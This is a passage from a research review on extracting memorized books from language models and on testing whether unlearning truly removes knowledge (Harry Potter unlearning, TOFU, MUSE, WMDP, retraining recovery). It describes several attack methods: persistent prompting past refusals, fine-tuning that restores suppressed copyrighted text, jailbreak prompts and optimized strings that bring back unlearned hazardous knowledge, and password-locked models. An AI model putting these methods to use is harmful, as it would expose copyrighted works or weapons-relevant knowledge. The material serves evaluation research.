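These figures can't be used to rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each one and mostly report the run that extracted the most text. This is a reasonable way to find out whether extraction is possible, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how often it would happen.

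*Harry Potter* was also unusual. The researchers tried 13 books published before 2020, and most runs gave an nv-recall of 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of three others: *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The rates for an ordinary novel are probably lower, because the researchers mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0% was about 3,200 words. Grok 3 scored only 1.3% on *A Game of Thrones*, but the book is so long that this was about 3,700 words.

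#### When a system produces nothing

GPT-4.1's score depends heavily on when it refused to continue. It stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the main test could not measure how much of the rest it had memorized. The researchers extracted more text with a more persistent version of the test, which restarted with the first sentence of each chapter. The refusal had lowered the score, but it was not evidence that the model hadn't memorized the later chapters.

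Extraction failed for two books on every system. Ahmed and colleagues included one of them, the novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, as a control. It came out in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data, so the systems could not have trained on it. The failure suggests that they could not simply guess how a novel continues. The other book, *The Duchess War* (2012), is in Books3. The failure there doesn't show that the book was missing from the training data, because the systems may have trained on it without memorizing it, or memorized it in a form that this test didn't reach.

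A score of zero also does not mean that a model knows nothing about a book. GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its output included the book's characters and paraphrased its opening scene. A filter for copied passages would not catch this output because it does not repeat the text verbatim.

Ahmed and colleagues found in December 2025 that their procedure still worked on some of the systems. By then Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. All four models are now old, and the results can't show how their successors would respond.

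### Fine-tuning on other books

Getting past refusals one request at a time is unreliable. Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using services that companies sell to customers. They trained the models to turn a plot summary into a passage in an author's style, as a writing assistant might have to do. To make the training examples, they cut novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then gave the fine-tuned models summaries from books not used in the fine-tuning examples and collected 100 answers to each.

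The test set contained 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average bmc@5 of 7.36%, and none of its answers reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. For 15 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same author's other books, and the average rose to 35.24%. For the other 32, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the test books, and the average rose to 48.54%.

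Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce more of other authors' books than those authors' own work did, probably because the second group contained more bestsellers. GPT-4o's coverage was 91.9% for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9% for *Twilight*, and Gemini's was 85.1% for *Sapiens*. Scores for Han Kang's *Human Acts*, also in that group, were between 25% and 29%.

#### Reading the scores

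A bmc@5 score can include chance matches, so a score of 25% does not mean that a model has memorized a quarter of the book. Novels share many five-word phrases, such as "at the end of the", and 100 answers to every prompt give a model many chances to produce one. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of chance matches by comparing books with the fine-tuned models' answers about unrelated books. The average score was 11.10%, although there was nothing to recall.

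GPT-4o's 7.36% before fine-tuning is below that level, so it isn't evidence of memorization. The comparison isn't exact, because the 11.10% comes from fine-tuned models, which write more like novelists and so probably use common phrases more often. This change in style may also explain some of the increase after fine-tuning.

The length of the matches is better evidence. In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of at least 50, which is roughly 3% of an average book. But for *Coraline*, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of the whole text, and shared phrases could not account for that. The study therefore gives very strong evidence of memorization for some books and fairly weak evidence for others.

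#### What the controls rule out

The fine-tuning data can't have supplied the text of *Coraline*, because Murakami didn't write it. The summaries are a more plausible source, since they keep the characters' names and the order of events. But if they had supplied the text, the models should have copied more where the summary was closer to the original. Liu and colleagues tested this on 73,170 excerpt-model pairs, using four measures of closeness, and found almost no correlation between closeness and copying.

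When the researchers trained on five other, randomly chosen authors instead of Murakami, the scores for the test books were almost the same. They also trained on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and tested the result on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. A customer could therefore cause this effect without uploading any copyrighted text.

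The most informative control used short stories written by a language model and attributed to an invented author. The researchers used as many examples as they had for Murakami. After fine-tuning on these stories, the coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose only slightly, with almost no long runs, which suggests that learning the task is not enough to make the model reproduce memorized text. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings back memorized text when the examples are text that the model saw in its original training.

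That explanation is plausible, but the synthetic stories used as a control were both new to the models and much simpler than Woolf's prose, so either difference could explain the result. A control using human-written novels from after the models' training would separate the two. The researchers also tried Woolf and the synthetic stories on only one test book, a famous one. These limits don't weaken the evidence that the models had memorized the text, but they leave some doubt about why fine-tuning makes the models reproduce it.

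### Which books and which users

All these studies overrepresent famous books, which are probably the worst cases for extraction. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's coverage and its number of ratings on Goodreads. Popular books appear in the training data many times, as complete editions, unauthorised copies and quotations.

This makes it hard for a developer to remove a book by deleting its file. The researchers took up to 50 of the longest extracted runs per book and searched for them in two very large collections of web text. On average, 61% of the runs had no exact match. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, 26% had no match. A developer who cleaned the training data with an exact search would have missed many copies, for much the same reason that Copilot's filter did.

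In at least some products, refusals and alignment keep long copied passages out of ordinary users' conversations. Across about 24,000 excerpts from 81 books, GPT-4o before fine-tuning never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. It followed the summaries in the prompts and wrote its own, rather florid version of each scene. But those prompts asked for an author's style, not the original text. When Ahmed and colleagues asked for the original text, two of their four systems provided it.

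People who want a book have little reason to extract it from a model. The run that recovered most of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, and the text still contained errors. Liu and colleagues' method needs a detailed summary of every few hundred words of the book, so in practice the user must already have a copy.

A customer who fine-tunes a model for honest reasons may be more exposed. Of the passages longer than 20 words that the fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different part of the book than the one in the prompt. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The customer would have no particular reason to suspect the text was Rushdie's, and a prompt filter could not have predicted it. An output filter might still help. Gemini's recitation check blocked some answers even after fine-tuning, which lowered the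 model's scores for several books without changing what it had memorized.

### One model at three stages

Customers can use GPT-4o only after alignment, so outsiders can't tell how much it would have recited before alignment. Meta published both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-405B. Liu and colleagues tested both versions on the same set of books, then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on Murakami and tested it again.

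| Stage of Llama-3.1-405B | bmc@5 |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| After instruction training | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| After further fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

The base model produced runs of up to 2,680 words. Instruction training had mostly suppressed the books' text rather than removed it, since fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have restored text that was gone from the weights. Testing only the instruction-trained version might have suggested that the books had been removed, because its lowest scores are about what chance would produce. Two French novels showed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

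The scores did not fully return to the base model's maximum. Instruction training may have destroyed some of the memorized text, or the fine-tuning may have failed to extract everything that was left. The result is a lower bound on how much text remained, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Liu and colleagues had no Llama trained without the books, which would at least have shown what the same fine-tuning produces when there is nothing to recover. They based their estimate of chance on the three other models they fine-tuned.

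## Tests that question an unlearned model in other ways

Meta didn't intend instruction training to erase books from Llama, so it isn't very surprising that much of the text remained in the model. Unlearning methods, however, are designed to erase material. The easiest way to check whether one worked is to ask the altered model about that material, or to measure how well it still predicts the text, without changing the weights again. The result depends heavily on how the tester asks.

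### Unlearning Harry Potter through its names

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, a small chat model from Meta, behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one hour of processor time, compared with over 184,000 hours for the model's original training.

They wanted to replace each word in the text with the one that a model without the books would have predicted. They preferred this to pushing the model away from the text, the step with the plus sign in the Varnholt recipe, for two reasons. When a character says "My name is Harry", a model needs only ordinary English to expect a name, so pushing it away from that sentence would damage its grasp of "my name is". And if the model is nearly certain that Harry's best friend is Ron, making "Ron" less likely mostly makes "Hermione" more likely. The model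 without the books did not exist, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

First, they trained a copy of Llama further on the books. The copy expected Harry Potter everywhere, and continued "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione although the prompt had nothing to do with the books. A word that scores higher in the copy than in the original is probably specific to the books, so this formula lowers its score:

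$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of raw scores, one for every possible next token, from the original model (baseline) or the copy (reinforced). ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a word whose score fell in the copy keeps its original score. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose the original gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "his" a score of 7, while the copy gives them 12 and 6. The new score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, while "his" stays at 7 and becomes the more likely of the two. The formula does little when the original already scores "Ron" so high that more training hardly changes the score.

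The second estimate relies on replacing names. GPT-4 listed the distinctive expressions in passages from the books and suggested a generic substitute for each, which produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original model then processed the books with these substitutions. It is unlikely to predict "magic" after "Jon studies", so its predictions here could stand in for those of a model that wasn't trained on the books. In the final version, these predictions replace the baseline scores in the formula.

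Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned Llama on the original text of the books, with the estimated words as the correct answers. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to practically zero. The model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and continued "Ron and Hermione went" with a trip to the park to play basketball.

Eldan and Russinovich measured the change with 300 prompts based on passages from the books, and had GPT-4 grade how much each answer revealed. This "familiarity" score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general language tests dropped only slightly. A few leaks remained. When asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts, but attributed it to a series called "Harry Hex". They warned that their test might miss knowledge that more unusual methods would reveal, and published the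 weights so that others could look for it.

### The same facts in another form

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested an unlearned model with different kinds of questions. On their version of the familiarity test, it scored 77% lower than the original Llama. They then changed the language, the context and the type of question.

| Change | Result |
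|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish or Russian | Both models scored much lower, and the unlearned one stayed below the original |
| Two jailbreak prompts | The unlearned model's familiarity rose modestly |
| A summary of the series, or the first lines of the first book, before the prompt | Its familiarity rose, and the gap to the original narrowed |
| Trivia with two possible answers | The gap became much smaller |
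| Trivia with short written answers | The unlearned model did slightly better than the original |

Eldan and Russinovich had measured success in the format that suited their method best. Their familiarity test checks free text for Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid. The model can answer a two-choice question without using those terms, because it only has to write A or B.

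Some of the trivia questions are weak evidence, however. One easy question offered Hedwig and Garfield as names for Harry's owl, and someone who has never read the books could rule out Garfield because he is a cartoon cat. A harder version offered Errol, another owl from the series. The short-answer result is more convincing because the model had to supply the name itself. But Lynch and colleagues had no Llama trained without the books, so it is unclear how many of their 1,239 questions such a model could have answered by guessing what sounded plausible.

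The method also reduced the model's familiarity with four of five related subjects it should have left alone, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

Later work casts doubt on Lynch and colleagues' fairly reassuring result for other languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian very easily drew Harry Potter facts from the same unlearned model. For example, it correctly described Severus Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. These are a few chosen examples, while Lynch and colleagues compared average scores, so both findings could be true. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) cites newer studies in which unlearning in one language did not necessarily carry over to others and could reinforce harmful content in them.

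### Three standard benchmarks

The Harry Potter experiments used improvised tests, but researchers now mostly compare unlearning methods on shared benchmarks. Three of the best known are TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

| Benchmark | Material to forget | Questions or measurements | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Questions about each author | Answers distributed like those of a retrained model |
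| MUSE | Harry Potter books or BBC news articles | Copied text, factual questions, and signs that the material was in the training data | Little recall, and no more signs of past training than in a retrained model |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | Questions with four choices | About 25% correct, the rate for guessing |

All three also check that the model still performs well on other material.

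#### TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A developer fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the fine-tuning data is the only source of the facts. Fine-tuning another copy without the chosen authors takes little compute, and that copy serves as a reference model, which the Harry Potter tests lacked.

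The main measurement is the truth ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(w_i \mid q)^{1/|w_i|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

For a question $q$, the numerator averages the model's probabilities for five wrong answers $w_i$, and the denominator is its probability for a reworded right answer $\tilde{a}$. The exponents correct for answer length. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the right one has 0.8, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still gives the right answer a higher probability, even if it no longer writes it.

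*Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024), which adapted Eldan and Russinovich's method, found that the retrained model, which never learned the facts, still gave some answers a higher probability than others, so its ratios were not near 1. Presumably even a model trained on nothing about an author assigns some birthplaces a higher probability than others. A method that made the model's probabilities more even across the answers therefore matched the retrained model less well.

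TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution of truth ratios. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced the widely used unlearning method NPO, counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. The smallest TOFU task has just 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a modest difference. None of the methods Maini and colleagues first tried unlearned effectively.

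#### MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also tests privacy, by checking whether someone can tell that the forgotten text was once in the training data. The usual method, membership inference, relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is usually lower for texts it trained on. Testers compare the loss on the forget set with the loss on texts the model never saw. They summarise the result as the AUC, the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores separate the groups no better than chance.

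$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A good score for privacy leakage is close to zero. An unlearned model can miss in either direction, because an unusually high loss on one person's records also suggests that somebody deleted them. Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods. Most reduced copying and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the most effective at reducing recall, but it sharply damaged the model's other abilities.

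In the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the retain set is a fan encyclopaedia about the series. A model that forgot the novels perfectly could still answer many plot questions from the encyclopaedia, much as the model in the WHO example still had the founding year from other pages. Factual recall near zero would then suggest that the method had removed too much.

#### WMDP

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *TULIP* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method. Testers pair the benchmark with MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge.

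WMDP has no reference model, so its target of 25% is only a proxy for the absence of knowledge. A model that answered "B" to every question would score about 25% regardless of what knowledge it contained. RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, cut the biology score of the open model Zephyr 7B from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Testing with slightly different questions weakens the impression of precise removal that these scores give.

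### A name filter that solves the test

In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues argue that unlearning benchmarks make it too easy to tell which questions the model should fail. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate questions for forgotten and retained material. They altered the questions only in ways an ordinary user might.

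In TOFU, the author's full name appears in nearly every question or answer. Thaker and colleagues therefore added a blocklist to a model that still had all the information about the authors it was meant to forget. The blocklist searched for those authors' names and replaced any matching answer with an apology. It withheld every forbidden answer in the two smaller tasks and 99.7% in the largest, where one question-answer pair used only a surname. It did not affect questions about other authors.

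TOFU's full scoring is harder to pass. The filter gives any answer containing a forbidden name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined, and a fixed apology doesn't resemble a retrained model's wrong guesses. Looser tests can be passed by denying knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried prompts and filters in place of retraining. One of its examples of successful unlearning is Llama 2's reply to a question about Hermione's time-travel device: "I'm afraid I've never heard of such a thing, Hermione."

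#### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Thaker and colleagues also joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should forget and the second about one it should retain. In one example, the retrained model gave a made-up answer to the first question and a correct answer to the second. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and garbles them, failed to flag the prompt, and the model answered both questions correctly. More often, ECO and the refusal-trained model treated the whole prompt as forbidden. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, did about equally well with single and paired questions, but its answers were worse overall.

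In the WMDP test, the researchers replaced one wrong answer in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology texts used for unlearning. The original Zephyr generally did slightly better with this change, probably because the new option was obviously wrong. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 percentage points, almost to the level of guessing.

RMU changed the model's weights, yet the model still reacted to a surface feature, much as the guards in the earlier experiments reacted to "kill". This is good evidence that a low WMDP score can come from the words in a question. It doesn't prove that the hazardous knowledge survived, since a method could in principle remove knowledge and also make the model oversensitive to a word.

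ECO's classifier had learned to rely on something even less relevant, the sentence that the testing software put before each question to name its subject. Many of the harmless subjects included the word "college", which the classifier used to separate the two sets perfectly. Without that sentence, its accuracy was 37%, worse than random guessing.

Li and colleagues, who designed WMDP, had warned that using it alone could give a false sense of safety, and Maini and colleagues, who designed TOFU, had written that it did not cover every scenario. Thaker and colleagues write that other researchers mostly ignore these warnings, and list four papers that tested unlearning on WMDP alone.

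### When the test may supply the answer

Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines stronger tests whose results other researchers had taken as proof that unlearning fails. Three of the eight researchers had helped create TOFU, a benchmark in which they found a problem.

Researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions about the others. Facts about one fictional person shouldn't reveal anything about another, so the answers must be partly guessable, probably because GPT-4 wrote them all. If an unlearned model answers questions about a forgotten TOFU author correctly after training on the others, some of those answers may therefore be guesses.

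#### A prompt with room for the answers

Another test places a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens before each WMDP question. In an earlier study, such a string had brought an unlearned model's biology score up to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues calculated how much information that would take. Picking one of four answers takes 2 bits, so about 1,300 questions at 55% need

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}$$

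The model has a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 tokens, so a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits and could in principle contain the answers.

The string had room for the answers, but that doesn't mean it contained them. The software that optimised it used fewer than ten questions, so it had no direct way to learn the answers to the others. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a small Llama model on the test until it had practically memorized the test, then used that model and seven questions to optimise a string. When they put the string before the questions for an ordinary copy of Llama, the copy's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

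They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge. The prompt may also have helped the ordinary Llama use knowledge it already had. Optimising a string without the model that had memorised the test would have helped separate these explanations. So the experiment weakens the earlier evidence of failed unlearning, but doesn't overturn it.

#### Letters and sentences

The format of the answer mattered more. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the testers took the letter it gave the highest probability as its answer, but 26.3% when they graded what it wrote. Lynch and colleagues had also found that their unlearned model revealed less in free text than in answers to trivia questions. These results are a good reason to report scores for several answer formats.

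Feng and colleagues saw the ranking of methods change as well. They used the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{length of the target text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

A high ratio suggests memorization, because a short prompt has little room to contain the answer. An earlier study that Feng and colleagues cite found that Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning did not change the ratio for the Harry Potter text. On WMDP, when the model chose among letters, RMU and NPO both slightly reduced the share of right answers that short prompts could produce. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU still reduced the share on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

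They recommend that testers limit and disclose how much information a test could add, and report results for every format a user might try. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Pal (2025) compares twelve methods on WMDP and reaches a similar conclusion about formats. Multiple-choice accuracy often overstated the methods' success because it ignored what the models wrote.

### Checking the test against true retraining

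Shankar and colleagues note that most researchers have no retrained model for comparison and rely on proxies. A common proxy is a membership score near chance, which many take as a sign that the model has forgotten. Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested that interpretation in *Deletion You Can Check*, where retraining was practical.

They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 records and treated 200 of them as a deletion request. They then fine-tuned the original models again on only the other 800. These retrained models had never seen the 200 records during fine-tuning, so a sound test should find no trace of those records. They repeated everything three times with different random seeds.

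Their membership score is a record's loss in the fine-tuned model divided by its loss in the model before fine-tuning. This adjusts for some records being harder to predict than others. They accepted a comparison only if the retrained model's average AUC was between 0.45 and 0.55.

| Records | Llama, retrained | Qwen, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA (research abstracts) | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.122 | 0.257 |

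The BookMIA scores are far from chance. An AUC of 0.257 separates the groups as well as 0.743 would, because a tester can reverse the ranking. Someone who trusted the benchmark would have concluded that retraining from scratch had not deleted the records.

The comparison group was at fault. BookMIA sorts books by whether they were probably in a model's original training data. Gulati and Wunder had taken the forget set from one group and the "unseen" texts from the other, so the two sets differed in more than the deletion. When they replaced the unseen texts with unused excerpts from the forget set's group, Qwen's AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523, inside the accepted range. They made this correction after seeing the problem and only for Qwen, so it doesn't establish what went wrong with Llama. A check before fine-tuning would not have caught the mismatch, because the AUC was then about 0.46 on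 both benchmarks.

#### Three conditions at once

A membership score can also reach 0.5 because the method has ruined the model. Gulati and Wunder therefore require an unlearned model to meet three conditions together:

- **Membership:** its AUC must be between 0.45 and 0.55 on a comparison that the retrained model has passed.
- **Targeted shift:** its loss on the forget set must rise by at least half as much as retraining raises it, while its loss on the retain set may move by at most a fifth of that amount.
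- **Utility:** its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, may rise by no more than 10% on the retained records or on separate test records.

The targeted shift for a set of records $P$ is

$$\text{TSF}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(D_f) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(D_f)}$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $D_f$ the forget set. Suppose retraining raises the loss on the deleted records from 2.0 to 2.4. The unlearned model must then reach at least 2.2 on those records, and its loss on the retained ones may change by no more than 0.08.

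The loss can also shift without any deletion. Fine-tuning again on all 1,000 ArxivMIA records with different randomness shifted it by almost zero, but a routine update with 200 new records produced 13% of the shift from true retraining. A small shift could therefore come from ordinary maintenance.

#### What passed

The retrained Llama met every condition on ArxivMIA in all three runs, but no tested setting of three approximate methods did. Two of these methods combined further training on the retain set with either gradient ascent or NPO. The third, SCRUB, trains a copy to imitate the old model on retained records and diverge from it on the deleted ones.

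Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent at seven closely spaced strengths. Four gave an average membership score in the accepted range but badly damaged the model, multiplying its perplexity on retained records by between 13 and 49 million. An auditor who checked only membership scores would have approved them. On the corrected BookMIA comparison, an aggressive setting scored 0.501, closer to chance than true retraining did, but failed the utility condition in every run.

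Averages could also be misleading. When the researchers averaged the three runs of one setting, the result met the conditions on shift and utility, but only one of the runs met both, and none of them met the condition on membership.

The study covers small models, short fine-tuning and a limited set of strengths, so it doesn't show that these methods must fail. The thresholds are engineering choices. Even a pass would apply only to the fine-tuning, because a record might also have been in the original training data. A stronger attack might also find what this loss score missed. The study does show convincingly that a membership score means little until testers have run the same comparison on a model that truly lacks the records.

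### Evidence of deletion for the user

A person who asks a company to delete data usually can't run any of these tests. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that a provider should be able to offer evidence, a property they call auditability. The provider compares the model before and after unlearning:

$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{before}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t)\big]$$

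Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of an answer with $T$ tokens. $G$ is large if the answer has become much less likely. If $G$ is large for the deleted records and near zero for the others, the provider can show that unlearning affected the right records. None of the eleven methods tested on TOFU and MUSE did well on all of auditability, forgetting, retention and privacy.

A test that separates deleted records from the rest very well can still give an individual user poor evidence. Gulati and Wunder found that similar before-and-after comparisons identified deleted records with an AUC above 0.99. But they projected that if only one record in 101 had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged as deleted would actually have been deleted.

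A large $G$ is also compatible with suppression. It shows that the new model is less likely to write an answer, but a model trained to hide the answer could produce the same gap. Where the gap is too small, Tiwary and colleagues train the model to widen it. This creates a privacy problem, because outsiders may notice the model's odd behaviour on deleted records.

Their solution has the original model write the answers and uses the unlearned model only as a detector. If a draft is much more likely under the original model than under the unlearned one, the software rejects it and tries again without the words that caused the rejection. On the largest TOFU task, this raised the average score for retained knowledge from 0.631 to 0.955. On MUSE's news articles, where the material to forget overlaps more with the material to retain, it lowered that score from 0.569 to 0.380.

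The arrangement may be enough for a provider that wants to document its response to a deletion request and keep the deleted facts out of the model's answers. But the provider has to keep running the model that learned the data, in effect behind an output filter. Tiwary and colleagues warn that the weights must stay secret, because someone who obtained them could use the widened gap to extract the records the user had asked to delete.

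## Tests that retrain or alter an unlearned model

Asking an unlearned model more questions doesn't always show whether it has lost a fact or only stopped giving it, so researchers also change the model and check whether the fact returns. They train it a little further, round its weights or disturb its internal activity. If the fact returns and the change couldn't have supplied it, the knowledge was still in the model.

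### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger define removal as leaving no information about the answer in the weights. To estimate how much remains, they split the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, T and V. They then train the unlearned model on T and ask it about V, a test they call retraining on T.

Suppose a developer has made a model forget a set of dates, including that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975 and that the game *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. A tester retrains the model on some of the dates, including the Spanish one, then asks about the others, including *Pac-Man*. Knowing the first group doesn't help anyone work out the second, so if the model now gets many of the second group right, it must have retained them after unlearning. In that case, unlearning had suppressed both groups in the same way, and retraining on one undid the suppression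 for both.

This argument fails if the facts depend on each other. If T mentioned that *Pac-Man* was a hit of 1980, the tester would simply have taught the model the answer. The biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP overlap a lot, so Deeb and Roger filtered them aggressively and kept 785 of 3,260. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Original training |
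| MMLU | Exam questions, in groups of subjects with little in common | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | The filtered WMDP questions | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random birth years | Fine-tuning |

In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of asking for it. They tested three methods:

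- **Gradient difference** is the recipe from the Varnholt example, which trains the model to predict the forget set worse and the retain set better.
- **RMU** works on the model's internal activity. When the input concerns the forgotten subject, it pushes the activity in certain layers towards random noise, and it tries to leave the activity for other inputs as it was.
- **Random incorrect answers** trains the model on sentences that state each of the wrong choices, for example that Juan Carlos became king in 1978.

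Deeb and Roger compared the methods at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on retained material by at most 5%. Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts, and training on random incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining on T, the models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on all three datasets from the original training.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the unlearning methods failed only because they had to protect the model's other knowledge. They made RMU stronger on the Years dataset until accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates.

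### Calculating the recovery rate

The 88% is a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

Both models get the same retraining, because practice with four-choice questions can help even a model that has forgotten nothing. The formula doesn't subtract the 25% a model would score by guessing. The invented numbers below show the effect of this.

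| Model, after retraining on T | Accuracy on V | Recovery rate | Recovery rate after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Unlearned, with most facts still there | 63% | 90% | 84% |
| Unlearned, with every fact gone | 25% | 36% | 0% |

The 84% is (63 − 25) / (70 − 25). The uncorrected formula still gives 36% (25 / 70) for a model that knows nothing. The correction changes high rates much less. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would become about 81%, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

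### Checking the test with known cases

Deeb and Roger tested whether retraining teaches a model the facts in V by retraining a Llama that had not been fine-tuned on the invented people in Random Birthdays. Its best score was 31.2%, so a model can learn very little about V from T. This score is also a better baseline to subtract than 25%, because it includes whatever the retraining adds by itself.

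The other three datasets had no such baseline, since no copy of Llama 3 lacked those facts. For these, the argument depends on how independent the facts appear to be. Independence seems a safe assumption for dates of unrelated events and a little less safe for exam questions. Models trained on data filtered to exclude the facts could provide the baseline.

The test could also miss knowledge that is there. Deeb and Roger therefore built a positive control, a model that they knew still contained the knowledge after unlearning. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays, until the model got 98% right. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half kept everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, while the model still got 82% of a separate group right. Retraining on T brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back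 to 83%.

This was a fairly hard case, because the model had to hide some people's birthdays and give out other people's. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. These could serve the same purpose, though a deliberately built lock may not resemble what an unlearning method does by accident.

In the main Random Birthdays experiment, recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answers. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never learned them would score about as low. The test did find hidden birthdays in the positive control, so these two methods probably removed most of the birthdays.

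Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts relatively superficially, which makes them easier to remove. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which add facts by fine-tuning and then test whether they can be erased, make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts from the original training. But this result comes from one dataset and was sensitive to its details. An earlier version accidentally gave a few people the same name, and retraining with that version did recover the birthdays.

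### Relearning from related text

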